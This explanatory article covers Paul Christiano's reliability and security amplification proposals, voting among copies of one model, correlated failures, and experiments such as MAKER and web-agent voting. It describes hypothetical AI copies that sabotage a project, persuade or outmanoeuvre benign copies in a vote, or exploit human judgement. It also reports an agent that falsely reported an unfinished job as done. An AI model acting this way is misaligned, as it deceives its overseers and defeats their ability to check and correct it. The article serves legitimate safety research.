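# Reliability and security amplification, and correlated failures among copies of one model

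## What are reliability and security amplification, and why might they be needed?

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two proposed ways of making an AI system more trustworthy by running one model many times and combining the results. Reliability amplification is meant to make the model's rare, random failures even less frequent, and security amplification to make it harder to find inputs that cause the model to fail. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed both in October 2016 as parts of a larger plan for training systems more capable than the people who supervise them.

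### Calls, copies and chains

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in a text called the prompt and produces a reply one small piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can yield different replies. A call is one run of a model on one prompt, with its own random draws. A copy is another call to the same trained model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine how it responds, so they can differ only in their prompts and random draws. A composite system combines many calls to produce its output.

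Capability amplification is Christiano's term for using many calls to a weaker model to build a stronger system. In his toy example, a model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Someone asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt a litre of water will dissolve (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and combines the replies to reach an answer that no single call contained, which is that sugar is about six times as soluble.

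But the final answer depends on all three replies. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time and a result that combines ten of its decisions, where any single failure spoils the whole. The chance that all ten go well is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the composite system fails about 9.6% of the time. If each of n calls fails with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which stays close to n × ε while that product is small. A hundred calls at 1% give a failure rate of 63%, and a thousand make failure almost certain. For a chain of a thousand calls to fail only 1% of the time, each call could fail only about once in 100,000 times.

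These figures treat the calls as independent. That matters less than one might expect for the ten-call chain, because its 9.6% failure rate is already near the worst case. The rate would be 1% if all ten calls always failed together and 10% if no two ever did. The other assumption, that one failure spoils everything, matters far more. *Justification and the Growth of Error* (Roush, 2013), a paper in the theory of knowledge, starts from the puzzle this assumption creates. If each added step of reasoning is another chance to go wrong, then checking a proof or consulting an expert should make people less reliable, and hardly anyone believes that. An added step increases risk if the result depends on it, but may reduce risk if it can catch another step's failure. Reliability amplification is an attempt to add enough error-catching steps to offset the risk from the others.

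### Two ways to fail

Two models with the same 1% failure rate can fail in very different ways. The difference lies in f(x), the probability, over the model's random sampling, that a call fails on input x. One model might have f(x) = 0.01 on every input, while another has f(x) = 1 on one input in a hundred and f(x) = 0 on the rest. If each is asked ten thousand different questions once, both will fail about a hundred times. The difference shows only when questions are repeated. When the first model fails, another call on the same question will almost certainly succeed, but when the second model fails on a question, it will fail on that question every time.

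A failure on an input where f(x) is small is a noise failure. For example, a model copying a sixteen-digit account number into a form might drop a digit once in several hundred tries. The number isn't hard to transcribe, and another copy of the model would probably get it right. A failure on an input where f(x) is large is an input-driven failure. For example, if a model habitually reads dates with the day first, it will enter an American invoice dated 03/04/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March nearly every time, and so will its copies.

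The two names mark the ends of a scale, and an input can fall between them, with f(x) = 0.3 for example. f(x) depends on how the software samples text as well as on the weights. Developers can switch random sampling off, so that the software always takes the most probable next piece of text. f(x) is then either 0 or 1, apart from the effect of small numerical differences between runs, and every failure is input-driven. Measuring f(x) can take many calls. If f(x) is 0.01, a tester needs about 300 calls on the same input to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Asking each question once gives an estimate of the average f(x) over the questions, but doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated on a few questions or spread across many.

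### The two problems stated

Christiano was concerned with failures of benign, or corrigible, behaviour, rather than slips such as dropped digits. A model behaves this way when it is honest and cooperative, and leaves people able to correct the system. He imagined a group of copies of himself working on a problem, one of whom might feel an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million. Reliability amplification would combine the copies into a group that has such an urge on only one day in a billion.

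He states the problem more exactly in terms of policies, where a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A model is ε-close to benign if its behaviour is at most a distance ε from that of some benign policy. Such a model can be pictured as drawing its policy at random at the start of the run, a benign one with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε. The task is to use such a model to build a composite system that has similar capability and is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. Without the capability requirement the problem would be trivial, since a system that never does anything is safe.

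Christiano's definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs, so a model that is ε-close to benign has f(x) no greater than ε on every input. Reliability amplification therefore starts from a model whose failures are all noise failures. It does not help with inputs on which the model nearly always fails, because the definition excludes them.

Security amplification covers the case that the definition leaves out, in which a model behaves well on most inputs but f(x) is unacceptably high on some bad ones. The task is to build from this model a composite system with fewer bad inputs. Progress could be measured by how often a random input is bad, but Christiano preferred to measure how hard it is to find a bad input, since a flaw that nobody can find in practice will do no damage. The two measures can differ widely. An ordinary user will almost never encounter an input that turns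 up once in a trillion random prompts, but an attacker who knows how to search may find it in an afternoon.

Even without a malicious attacker, training a system heavily to win a person's approval amounts to a search through possible outputs, which may settle on those that exploit some weakness in the person's judgement. A model that has learned to imitate people can be exploited in the same way, because inputs that lead people to behave badly will tend to have the same effect on a good imitation of them.

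Security amplification only has to lower f(x) on a bad input enough for reliability amplification to reduce it further. If it can turn an attack that succeeds nine times in ten into one that succeeds once in a thousand, the remaining failures are random, and reliability amplification can reduce them. Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction. *Iterated Amplification*, for instance, introduces reliability amplification with a system that goes wrong "especially when faced with rare or unusual inputs". If a failure recurs whenever the unusual input does, it is a problem for security amplification, however rare the input is.

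The word "failure" is also ambiguous. It can mean a mistake of fact, such as a wrong date on an invoice, or a value lapse, in which the model pursues or permits something its developers meant it to refuse, such as sabotaging a task or helping with a crime. In a later talk on how the parts of alignment research fit together, Christiano distinguished how reliably a system avoids mistakes from whether it is trying to do what people want, and hoped that reliability would improve as systems became more competent. His 2016 proposal was about what the system is trying to do. The definition of f(x) covers both kinds of failure, but measuring f(x) for mistakes does not show how large it is for value lapses, and the two could be distributed quite differently across inputs.

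### The plan behind the proposals

Christiano's reason for building a system out of so many calls was supervision. People usually train an AI system by showing it how to do a task or by judging its attempts, but OpenAI, where Christiano later worked, points out that some tasks, such as designing a transit system or securing a large computer network, are too complicated for a person to do either. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a whole range of things the AI might have done.

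His solution was to strengthen the supervisor along with the system. A person starts with a weak model and uses many copies of it, each working on part of the problem, to produce better answers than either the person or the model could give alone. This is capability amplification, as in the salt and sugar example. The composite system is slow and expensive, so the next step is to train a new, faster model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Usually, the composite system, or teacher, answers a large set of training questions, and training adjusts the new model, or student, to match those answers as closely as possible. The student then replaces the weak model, and the cycle repeats. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collects his posts on the subject and is named after this loop.

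Repeating the process makes the chaining problem serious enough to threaten the whole plan. Suppose a model fails once in a million calls, each round combines ten calls, and the student fails exactly as often as its teacher. The failure rate reaches 1% after four rounds, 9.5% after five and 63% after six. Christiano concluded that if the student learns by imitation, something has to reduce the failure rate between rounds. He allowed a partial exception for reinforcement learning, in which the composite system scores the student's actions instead of supplying answers to imitate. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is wrong 1% of the time, its errors change an action's average score by at most 0.01, so a student that learns from the averages should still avoid very bad actions. But an imperfectly trained student may still have some chance of making a bad decision, and later rounds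 would multiply that chance.

Reliability amplification reduces capability, because copies that spend time checking one another (Christiano proposed that three of them discuss and then vote) have less time for the task itself. The plan works only if some mixture of capability and reliability amplification improves both capability and reliability. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Such a mixture exists if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. For example, suppose capability amplification adds one unit of capability and multiplies the failure rate by ten, while reliability amplification subtracts half a unit and divides the failure rate by a hundred. Three rounds of the first and two of the second leave the system two units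 more capable, with a tenth of its original failure rate. If reliability amplification only halved the failure rate for the same loss of capability, no mixture would improve both. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that real procedures would meet the condition.

The first model in the loop learns from people and inherits their vulnerabilities. Security amplification is meant to leave the student in each round with fewer of them than its teacher's components had. Christiano acknowledged that the process would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from people. Any that the training method introduces would need a separate remedy.

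### Ten copies and one bad argument

The main objection to this approach is that copies of one model are too alike to correct one another. Christiano himself gave an example. Suppose a clever argument would convince him to sabotage a project he is working on with copies of himself. If ten copies hear the argument, all ten become saboteurs. In terms of f(x), if the argument works on a copy nine times in ten, then on average nine of the ten copies will vote the wrong way, and the vote will confirm the failure. A medical illustration in *Iterated Amplification* has the same weakness. Three instances of one language model "independently" read a patient's symptoms, and the majority diagnosis wins. The vote protects the patient if one instance makes a mistake. But if the symptoms point to the wrong disease, all three instances read them with the same weights, and their agreement is worth little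 more than one opinion. Christiano conceded the point for reliability amplification and left the problem to security amplification, through a scheme (meta-execution) that divides the argument so that no copy hears all of it. The value of voting therefore depends on how many of real models' failures are noise, and voting will help little if most of the failures that matter are input-driven.

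## How is voting among copies supposed to make rare failures rarer?

Engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by installing three of each part and using the majority output, a method called triple redundancy. Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification starts from the same idea, but three copies of an AI model deciding what to do differ from three identical circuits in ways that make the scheme harder to carry out and its benefit harder to predict.

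### Three machines and a majority

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked how a large network of unreliable switches could give trustworthy results. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the output that most of them gave. Suppose there are three machines, and each errs with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, which has probability ε³. The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so the majority errs about once in 3,400 times, compared with once in 100 for a single machine. The gain grows as ε shrinks. If each machine errs once in a million times, the majority errs about three times in a trillion.

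This result requires that the machines' errors be independent and that all properly working machines give the same output. Without these conditions, von Neumann could guarantee only that the trio would err at most three times as often as a single machine. He wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let errors depend on one another and on the state of the whole network.

The device that counts the votes may also err. If it does so with probability v, the trio's error rate becomes v + (1 − 2v)(3ε² − 2ε³). With ε = 0.01 and v = 0.001, the rate is about 0.0013, and most of that comes from the counter. More layers of voting can't remove this error, because the last counter can always err. Von Neumann found that with repeated voting the error rate settles a little above v when v is small, and at about 10% when v is 8%. If v is one in six or more, the rate drifts towards 50%, and the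 output becomes worthless. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000 parts. He called it impractical and went on to a design that sends each signal along a large bundle of lines.

In Christiano's scheme, ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts. The weak point is the copies' judgement when they vote, because they are the same copies whose reliability is in doubt.

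### Three copies and an approval vote

The scheme is simplest for a single decision. The system starts three copies of the model, which discuss the decision for a while and then each propose an action. Each copy marks every proposal it finds acceptable, a method known as approval voting. The software picks the proposal with the most marks, breaking ties at random. Christiano thought this was the natural way to make failures rarer, and wasn't sure what else he would try if no variant of it worked. He added it to the public code for ALBA, an early version of his training plan, and moved the problem of rare failures from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement.

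Suppose a hospital asks three copies to choose a supplier of ventilators. Two are benign and propose firms A and B, either of which would do. The third is bad and proposes firm C, whose ventilators are faulty. The benign copies mark A and B as acceptable, and the bad copy marks only C. A and B have two marks each and C has one, so the hospital gets a sound supplier. Suppose instead that the bad copy convinces one benign copy that C is acceptable too. All three firms then have two marks, and C wins the random draw a third of the time. If the bad copy convinces both benign copies, C has three marks and wins outright.

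The scheme assumes that the model is ε-close to benign in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, one distribution describes the policies that a copy of the model might turn out to follow, and the other contains only benign policies. The distance between them is at most ε, so the chance of drawing a copy that isn't benign is also at most ε. For a language model, one can imagine the software making all the random draws for a call before the call begins. Each possible set of draws then fixes a policy, and the chance of getting a set that produces a bad policy is at most ε.

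So ε is a probability over draws of the policy and does not depend on which question the copy receives. A benign copy must stay benign whatever the other copies tell it during the discussion. A bad copy can still mislead a benign one about whether firm C is any good, but by definition it cannot persuade the benign copy to want to harm the hospital. This is a strong assumption, given Christiano's own example of the clever argument that turns him into a saboteur.

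### How much the vote gains

With ε = 0.01, all three copies are benign about 97% of the time. Exactly one is bad with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.029, and two or more are bad with probability about 0.0003. Two bad copies can outvote the benign one, so counting every such case as a failure is reasonable. How often a lone bad copy prevails matters most, since having exactly one bad copy is about a hundred times as common as having two or more.

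Suppose a lone bad copy wins the vote 5% of the time. In the hospital example, this is roughly what would happen if each benign copy independently failed to recognize its proposal as bad 7% of the time. The total failure rate is then 0.029 × 0.05 + 0.0003, or about 0.0018. Voting makes failure between five and six times rarer, while perfect recognition of bad proposals would make it more than thirty times rarer.

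The gap widens as the copies become more reliable. If a lone bad copy prevails with probability p, the total failure rate is close to 3pε + 3ε². When ε is small, the first term makes up almost all of the total, because it shrinks in proportion to ε while the second shrinks in proportion to ε². The vote then divides the failure rate by about 1/(3p), which is 6.7 when p is 5%, however small ε becomes.

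| Failure rate of one copy | Trio, if a lone bad copy never prevails | Trio, if it prevails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 66,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 333 billion | 1 in 6.7 million |

If the copies can't tell good proposals from bad and pick one at random, p is one third and the failure rate stays at ε. Choosing better than chance therefore lowers the failure rate when ε is small. Christiano hoped to lower it further by repeating the procedure, so that three trios vote, then three groups of nine, and so on. If each round divided the failure rate by 6.7, four rounds and 81 copies would bring it from one in a million to below one in a billion.

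But p is unlikely to stay the same from round to round. A bad proposal that reaches the second round has already won a vote among copies of the same model. It will tend to be one of the more persuasive bad proposals, so the next set of copies will probably fall for it more often than the first.

A single large group faces much the same difficulty. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says he thinks reliability amplification is probably possible because a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member. This holds if the group is small compared with 1/ε. If one copy in a million is bad, a group can have up to 45 members before the chance of two bad ones reaches one in a billion. But the chance of one bad member rises to 45 in a million. To bring the failure rate down to one in a billion, the other 44 could fail to stop a lone bad copy only about once in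 45,000 times. This would be easy if each of the 44 judged the bad copy's proposal independently, since it would have to fool many of them at once. But if a proposal fools copies in general, adding more copies won't push the failure rate below an error floor.

### Agreeing on one of many good answers

Von Neumann's second condition, that machines working properly all give the same output, holds for an adding circuit but not for most of what people ask of an AI system. Three copies working properly will write three different replies to a customer's complaint, so a vote that counts identical replies will produce no majority.

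People who work on software reliability have long distinguished matching outputs from correct ones. To protect a critical program, several teams can write it separately and let the versions vote. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposed a model of such voting that treats agreement and correctness separately, focusing on programs with few possible outputs. If the only outputs are yes and no, two versions that are both wrong must agree, even if they went wrong for unrelated reasons. A customer letter poses the opposite problem, since there are so many acceptable letters that copies may never agree even when they all write good ones.

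Christiano used an example of this kind to show that reliability amplification is impossible without a further assumption. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies that picked good answers have no way of agreeing with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest. Three copies will pick three different answers about 97% of the time. When two do match, the bad answer is as likely to be their shared choice as any particular good one, so the failure rate stays at 1% however many copies vote.

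The copies talk before they vote, and may approve more than one proposal, so that two benign copies with different answers can each recognise the other's as acceptable and approve it. If each copy approves only its own proposal, all three get one approval, and the random draw picks the bad one a third of the time. The failure rate is then close to ε, about what it would be without a vote.

Voting is harder to apply to a task that takes many steps. Suppose three copies are to write a large program, and each begins by working out a design without sharing it. They vote on the first file, and the winner is a file that makes sense only as part of one copy's design. The group now depends on that copy, because the other two don't know its design and can't continue the work if it fails. Holding a new vote at every step doesn't solve the problem, since those two can't propose or judge the next step.

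Christiano's solution was to require that if one copy could produce a private plan or set of notes alone, the group could produce a shared version that does the same job. He called this shared version a consensus state. Any copy could then take over from any other. He also allowed a weaker arrangement, in which only pairs of copies can build a shared plan, provided the third can judge between them if one fails later.

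Language models make part of this easier, because a plan written as text can go into every copy's prompt. But the group still has to choose or write the plan, and if a bad copy contributed to it, every later step may build on what that copy added. The copies voting on the plan would have to catch the bad addition, possibly long before it had any visible effect.

### A clever opponent and a shorter working day

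The scheme also assumes that the three copies are about equally able. Christiano's extreme case is a model that is usually a friendly human and occasionally a malicious superintelligence. If two humans and a superintelligence debate what to do, the superintelligence will probably get its way even if it is wrong.

A bad copy may not need to win the vote for its preferred option, because it can break ties. In the hospital example, firms A and B were tied with two marks each. If the bad copy gives up on C and marks A, then A wins by three to two. The bad copy thereby chooses between two proposals that the benign copies consider equally good, and with ε = 0.01 it gets this opportunity in nearly 3% of decisions. This does little harm if the benign copies understand the proposals as well as it does, since they can compare the two and favour the better one. But a much cleverer bad copy might know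 that firm A will go bankrupt in a year and leave the hospital without spare parts, which the benign copies can't guard against because they can't foresee it.

Using copies helps here because they have the same weights, so a bad copy should have roughly the same abilities as the others. It does have one advantage, because it can put all its effort into persuasion while the others are trying to solve the problem.

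Debate also uses up part of the fixed period, such as a day, that Christiano's copies have to respond, so the group may decide less well than its members could have alone. Christiano wasn't sure that anything could make up for this loss. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, triple redundancy triples the hardware but leaves each machine's work unchanged.

His plan for combining the two procedures requires capability amplification to add more capability for each tenfold rise in the failure rate than voting takes away for each tenfold fall.

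This balance depends heavily on whether the benign copies can recognise a bad proposal. Suppose a vote removes as much capability as two rounds of capability amplification add, and that these two rounds multiply the failure rate by a hundred. With perfect recognition, the vote reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε² and the two rounds raise it to 300ε², which is an improvement whenever ε is below 1 in 300. But if a lone bad copy prevails 5% of the time, the vote divides the failure rate by less than seven, and the system ends up about fifteen times less reliable than it began, however small ε was. Christiano expected that the gain would usually be a constant factor like this, and hoped that the factor would be large. He also noted that the people and the training method behind the model would limit how reliable the system could become.

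### Where the randomness comes from

Readers of Christiano's post questioned whether copies of one model fail independently. One objected that the mechanism relies on independent results and that combining three identical agents isn't useful. Christiano agreed, and pointed to the "all inputs" requirement in his definition and to security amplification for models that don't meet it. His reply makes the scheme consistent by assuming the independence that the reader doubted. Voting would work for a model that fits the definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether any real model does.

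Von Neumann faced a similar problem in his bundles of lines. At one point in the circuit, each line splits into three branches that always carry the same signal, right or wrong, so a majority vote among them would be useless. He therefore added a stage that shuffles the lines so that each vote combines signals from different sources. Copies of a single model don't provide different sources to shuffle, because they all have the same weights. If they also have the same prompt and random sampling is off, taking a vote among three copies is in effect the same as using one.

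Another reader pointed out that voting raises the failure rate on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each copy fails on an input 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies fails 97.2% of the time. The same reader also asked why failures would be random. A model presumably turns against its users in response to something it has read, so some inputs should make it do so nearly every time. Christiano's answer is to break such inputs into pieces too small to cause trouble, but the reader asked what failures would be left for a vote to remove if the pieces were always safe.

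Christiano's example of a random failure, an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million, doesn't explain what causes it, but there are at least two plausible causes. One is sampling, which will occasionally start a call down a path that the model would hardly ever take. The other is security amplification itself, since part of Christiano's idea is to make copies somewhat unpredictable, so that an attacker can't be sure of making any of them produce a particular phrase. Some attacks will still occasionally succeed, and these are random failures that voting is meant to reduce.

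The reader also suggested that reliability amplification would be unnecessary if training methods worked perfectly in the worst case. That is true, since a model with f(x) = 0 on every input has no failures to remove. But an imperfect method might leave f(x) at one in a million on every input, and voting is most useful in that situation.

Random sampling explains mistakes more easily than sabotage. One unlucky draw can change a digit in an account number, but sabotage usually takes several steps that fit together, so a call that took the first step by chance would have to keep going. It might, because a language model tends to continue in the same vein as the text it has already produced. How often that happens depends on the model and can't be inferred just from the fact that words are drawn at random.

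## How far has voting on small steps been taken in practice?

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model carry out more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake by having copies of it vote on each step. Their system, MAKER, is simpler than Christiano's scheme because the copies don't discuss the step or approve one another's proposals. Ordinary software counts identical replies, as in von Neumann's trio of machines, so the method needs steps that have one correct answer.

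### One move per call

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 7 moves for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier experiments, a model had to write out the entire solution by itself. Models usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

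Each model call in MAKER makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so the millionth prompt is no more confusing than the first. Meyerson and colleagues found that a model's failure rate per step stayed about the same as they added disks.

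Small steps also make voting possible. If a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time, a call that produces 1,000 moves will get them all right about 13.5% of the time, and one that produces 10,000 will do so about once in 500 million tries. Copies producing 10,000 moves per call would almost never give the same correct reply twice.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

On each step, the software keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other, so it collects more votes on steps where the copies disagree.

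Let p be the probability that a call gives the correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the result for the worst case, in which all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer. The correct answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches either k or −k. Any sequence of votes that ends in the correct answer winning has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. This gives the probability that the vote gets a step right:

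1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote does, so the probability for the whole task is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

To reach a target probability t, k must be at least ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up to a whole number. This grows only with ln s, the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 0.998, each extra vote of required lead allows a task about 500 times as long:

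| Required lead k | Chance that the vote gets a step wrong | Longest task with a 95% chance of success | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 25 steps | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 12,800 steps | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 6.4 million steps | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 3.2 billion steps | 99.998% |

A lead of one means accepting the first reply, so the top row describes a system without voting. That system would make about 2,100 wrong moves over the twenty-disk puzzle, and its chance of making none is less than 1 in 10^900.

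With k = 3, MAKER needs an average of only 3.01 calls per step, because the copies nearly always agree at once. A plain majority vote among three copies uses almost as many calls but would get about 13 steps wrong, because it accepts an answer that wins by two votes to one, whereas MAKER would ask again.

### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of steps to estimate p and the cost of reaching a 95% chance of success. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model that does not write long chains of reasoning before it answers. More advanced reasoning models cost more and had similar failure rates on such small steps. Typical failure rates were around 1 in 1,000, lower than the 1 in 500 assumed in the table, but both rates require k = 3.

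With that setting, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It would also have done so under a looser rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes, regardless of its lead.

The puzzle was useful because the correct move is known at every step, so the researchers could check everything the copies did. The solution itself had no value, since a short program can produce it.

### Failures at the same step

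The formulas use the same p for every step, so they assume that all failures are noise failures. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step failed in both runs. At a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, each run would have contained 10 to 20 failures. Nearly all would have recurred if they had been input-driven, so most failures on this puzzle were noise.

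But the test could easily have missed a few hard steps. The sample covered about 1% of the task's million steps, so if there were ten steps on which most copies fail, the sample had a 91% chance of missing all ten.

The full run showed signs that some steps were harder than others. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. That number was much higher when the researchers included very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. A few steps had unusually high failure rates for no apparent reason.

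MAKER deals with part of this problem by discarding suspicious replies, a technique that Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The software ignores any reply that exceeds 750 tokens (pieces of text) or breaks the required format, and makes another call instead. The idea is that replies with muddled reasoning tend to be long and badly formatted. At step 539,011, for example, one reply treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore listed three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and went back and forth until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

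Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average failure rate, and the required k stayed the same. But discarding them reduced the number of steps that started with two wrong votes, especially once the software stopped repairing badly formatted replies. That reduction matters more to a voting system than the average failure rate, because two wrong votes can decide a step only if both are cast on that step.

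In coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, a missing symbol is easier to deal with than a wrong one, because the receiver knows where the problem is. Discarding a bad reply turns a wrong vote into a missing one, which takes one more call to replace. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) extends coding theory to networks of AI agents in which every failure is a missing output, such as when a checker times out. The theory excludes confident wrong answers and correlated failures. Discarding replies can't remove those either, unless they come with a visible symptom.

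### The step that took 18 votes

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2, so disk 2 was on top. The correct replies moved disk 2. In the wrong ones, the model read the list from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disk, and put disk 13 on that peg, which is illegal because disk 2 is smaller. These illegal moves passed the format check, which confirmed only that all twenty disks were present.

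The correct answer won partly by luck. The wrong replies made the same illegal move, but some wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the peg's list and others wrote it at the end. MAKER compares the resulting position as well as the move, so it counted these as different answers. The correct answer led both by three after 18 votes, so it must have had 8, 9 or 10 votes. That leaves 10, 9 or 8 for the illegal move, or about half the total. If MAKER had compared only the moves, neither move would have been three votes ahead at that point.

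A single slightly harder step would probably have made the run fail. Suppose that on one step p is only 0.4 and all the wrong replies agree. At k = 3, the wrong answer wins with probability 1.5³/(1 + 1.5³), or about 77%. Requiring a larger lead raises that probability to 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10. Even at k = 3, one such step lowers the chance of completing the whole task from 99% to about 23%, and ten lower it to 1 in 2.6 million. Yet one such step raises the average failure rate by less than one in a million, so no estimate of the average would reveal it.

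*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for repeated sampling from one model. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

The remaining questions can look easy. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which can write complex fluid-dynamics simulations, gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even number of 1s and made a mistake in multiplying 127 by 82. Breaking a task into small steps doesn't guarantee that each step will be easy for a model.

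Sampling temperature also affects the risk of copies failing together. A lower temperature makes the software choose the most probable next piece of text more often. MAKER used a temperature of 0 for the first vote on each step and 0.1 for the others. If a model gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at 0.1 produces the more probable one about 98% of the time. This reduces occasional errors when the right answer is more probable, but makes nearly all the copies fail when the wrong one is. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes for harder tasks.

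### When nobody supplies the strategy

MAKER's copies only had to follow a correct strategy that the researchers had put in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight (working out what to do). In a smaller experiment, they had gpt-4.1-mini do some of the planning too. Copies proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system chose the partial and final answers the same way. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This is closer to Christiano's scheme because the copies judge one another's proposals, but multiplication has only one right answer and well-known ways to split it up.

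Splitting office work into subtasks can make results worse if the model misunderstands the subtasks. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents, which are models that operate software for a user, on long, repetitive computer tasks. The agents performed worse when a program gave them the work one subtask at a time. In one run, the agent completed four subtasks and then, on the fifth, removed receipts that it had correctly uploaded, searched for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The next call continued from that point, misread its own instructions and reported the job as done. The system didn't use voting. Voting might have caught a stray click, but it would have been less useful here because the agent had misunderstood the subtask, and other copies given the same instructions could well have made the same mistake.

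### Steps with more than one good answer

A person booking a flight can reasonably begin by choosing the date or the destination. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tried voting on steps of this sort. They had gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, carry out tasks on websites. At each step, the software collected several proposed actions, a language model grouped those that meant the same thing, and the largest group won. The share of tasks completed depended on the number of calls per step and on the set of tasks:

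| Calls per step | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on real websites) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, voting helped a little and then stopped helping. On the real websites, which took more steps per task, it made the agent steadily worse while using about twenty times as much computation. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for good actions were split because the actions were worded differently and the grouping failed to match them. Another possible cause is that voting makes failure more likely on steps where the model's most common action is wrong. Better grouping would fix the split votes but not this second problem, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell which caused the decline.

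The researchers then replaced the vote count with an arbiter, a further call to the same model that sees the proposed actions and picks one. With five proposals per step, this raised success on the real websites from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%. Copies of one model can sometimes recognise a better proposal than the most popular one, as Christiano's scheme requires. But in one run, the arbiter rejected the right action, which nine of ten copies had proposed, and this derailed the task. Runs in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because the arbiter overruled more often on hard tasks.

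Calling the arbiter only when the votes were divided gave the best results, with success rates of 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on the real websites. Both figures come from the best of several cut-offs the researchers tried, and the average over all cut-offs on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

Voting once on the final answers avoids having to match individual actions, but it helps only if separate runs go wrong in different ways. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta attributes these small gains to early wrong actions, which often lead separate runs to the same wrong answer.

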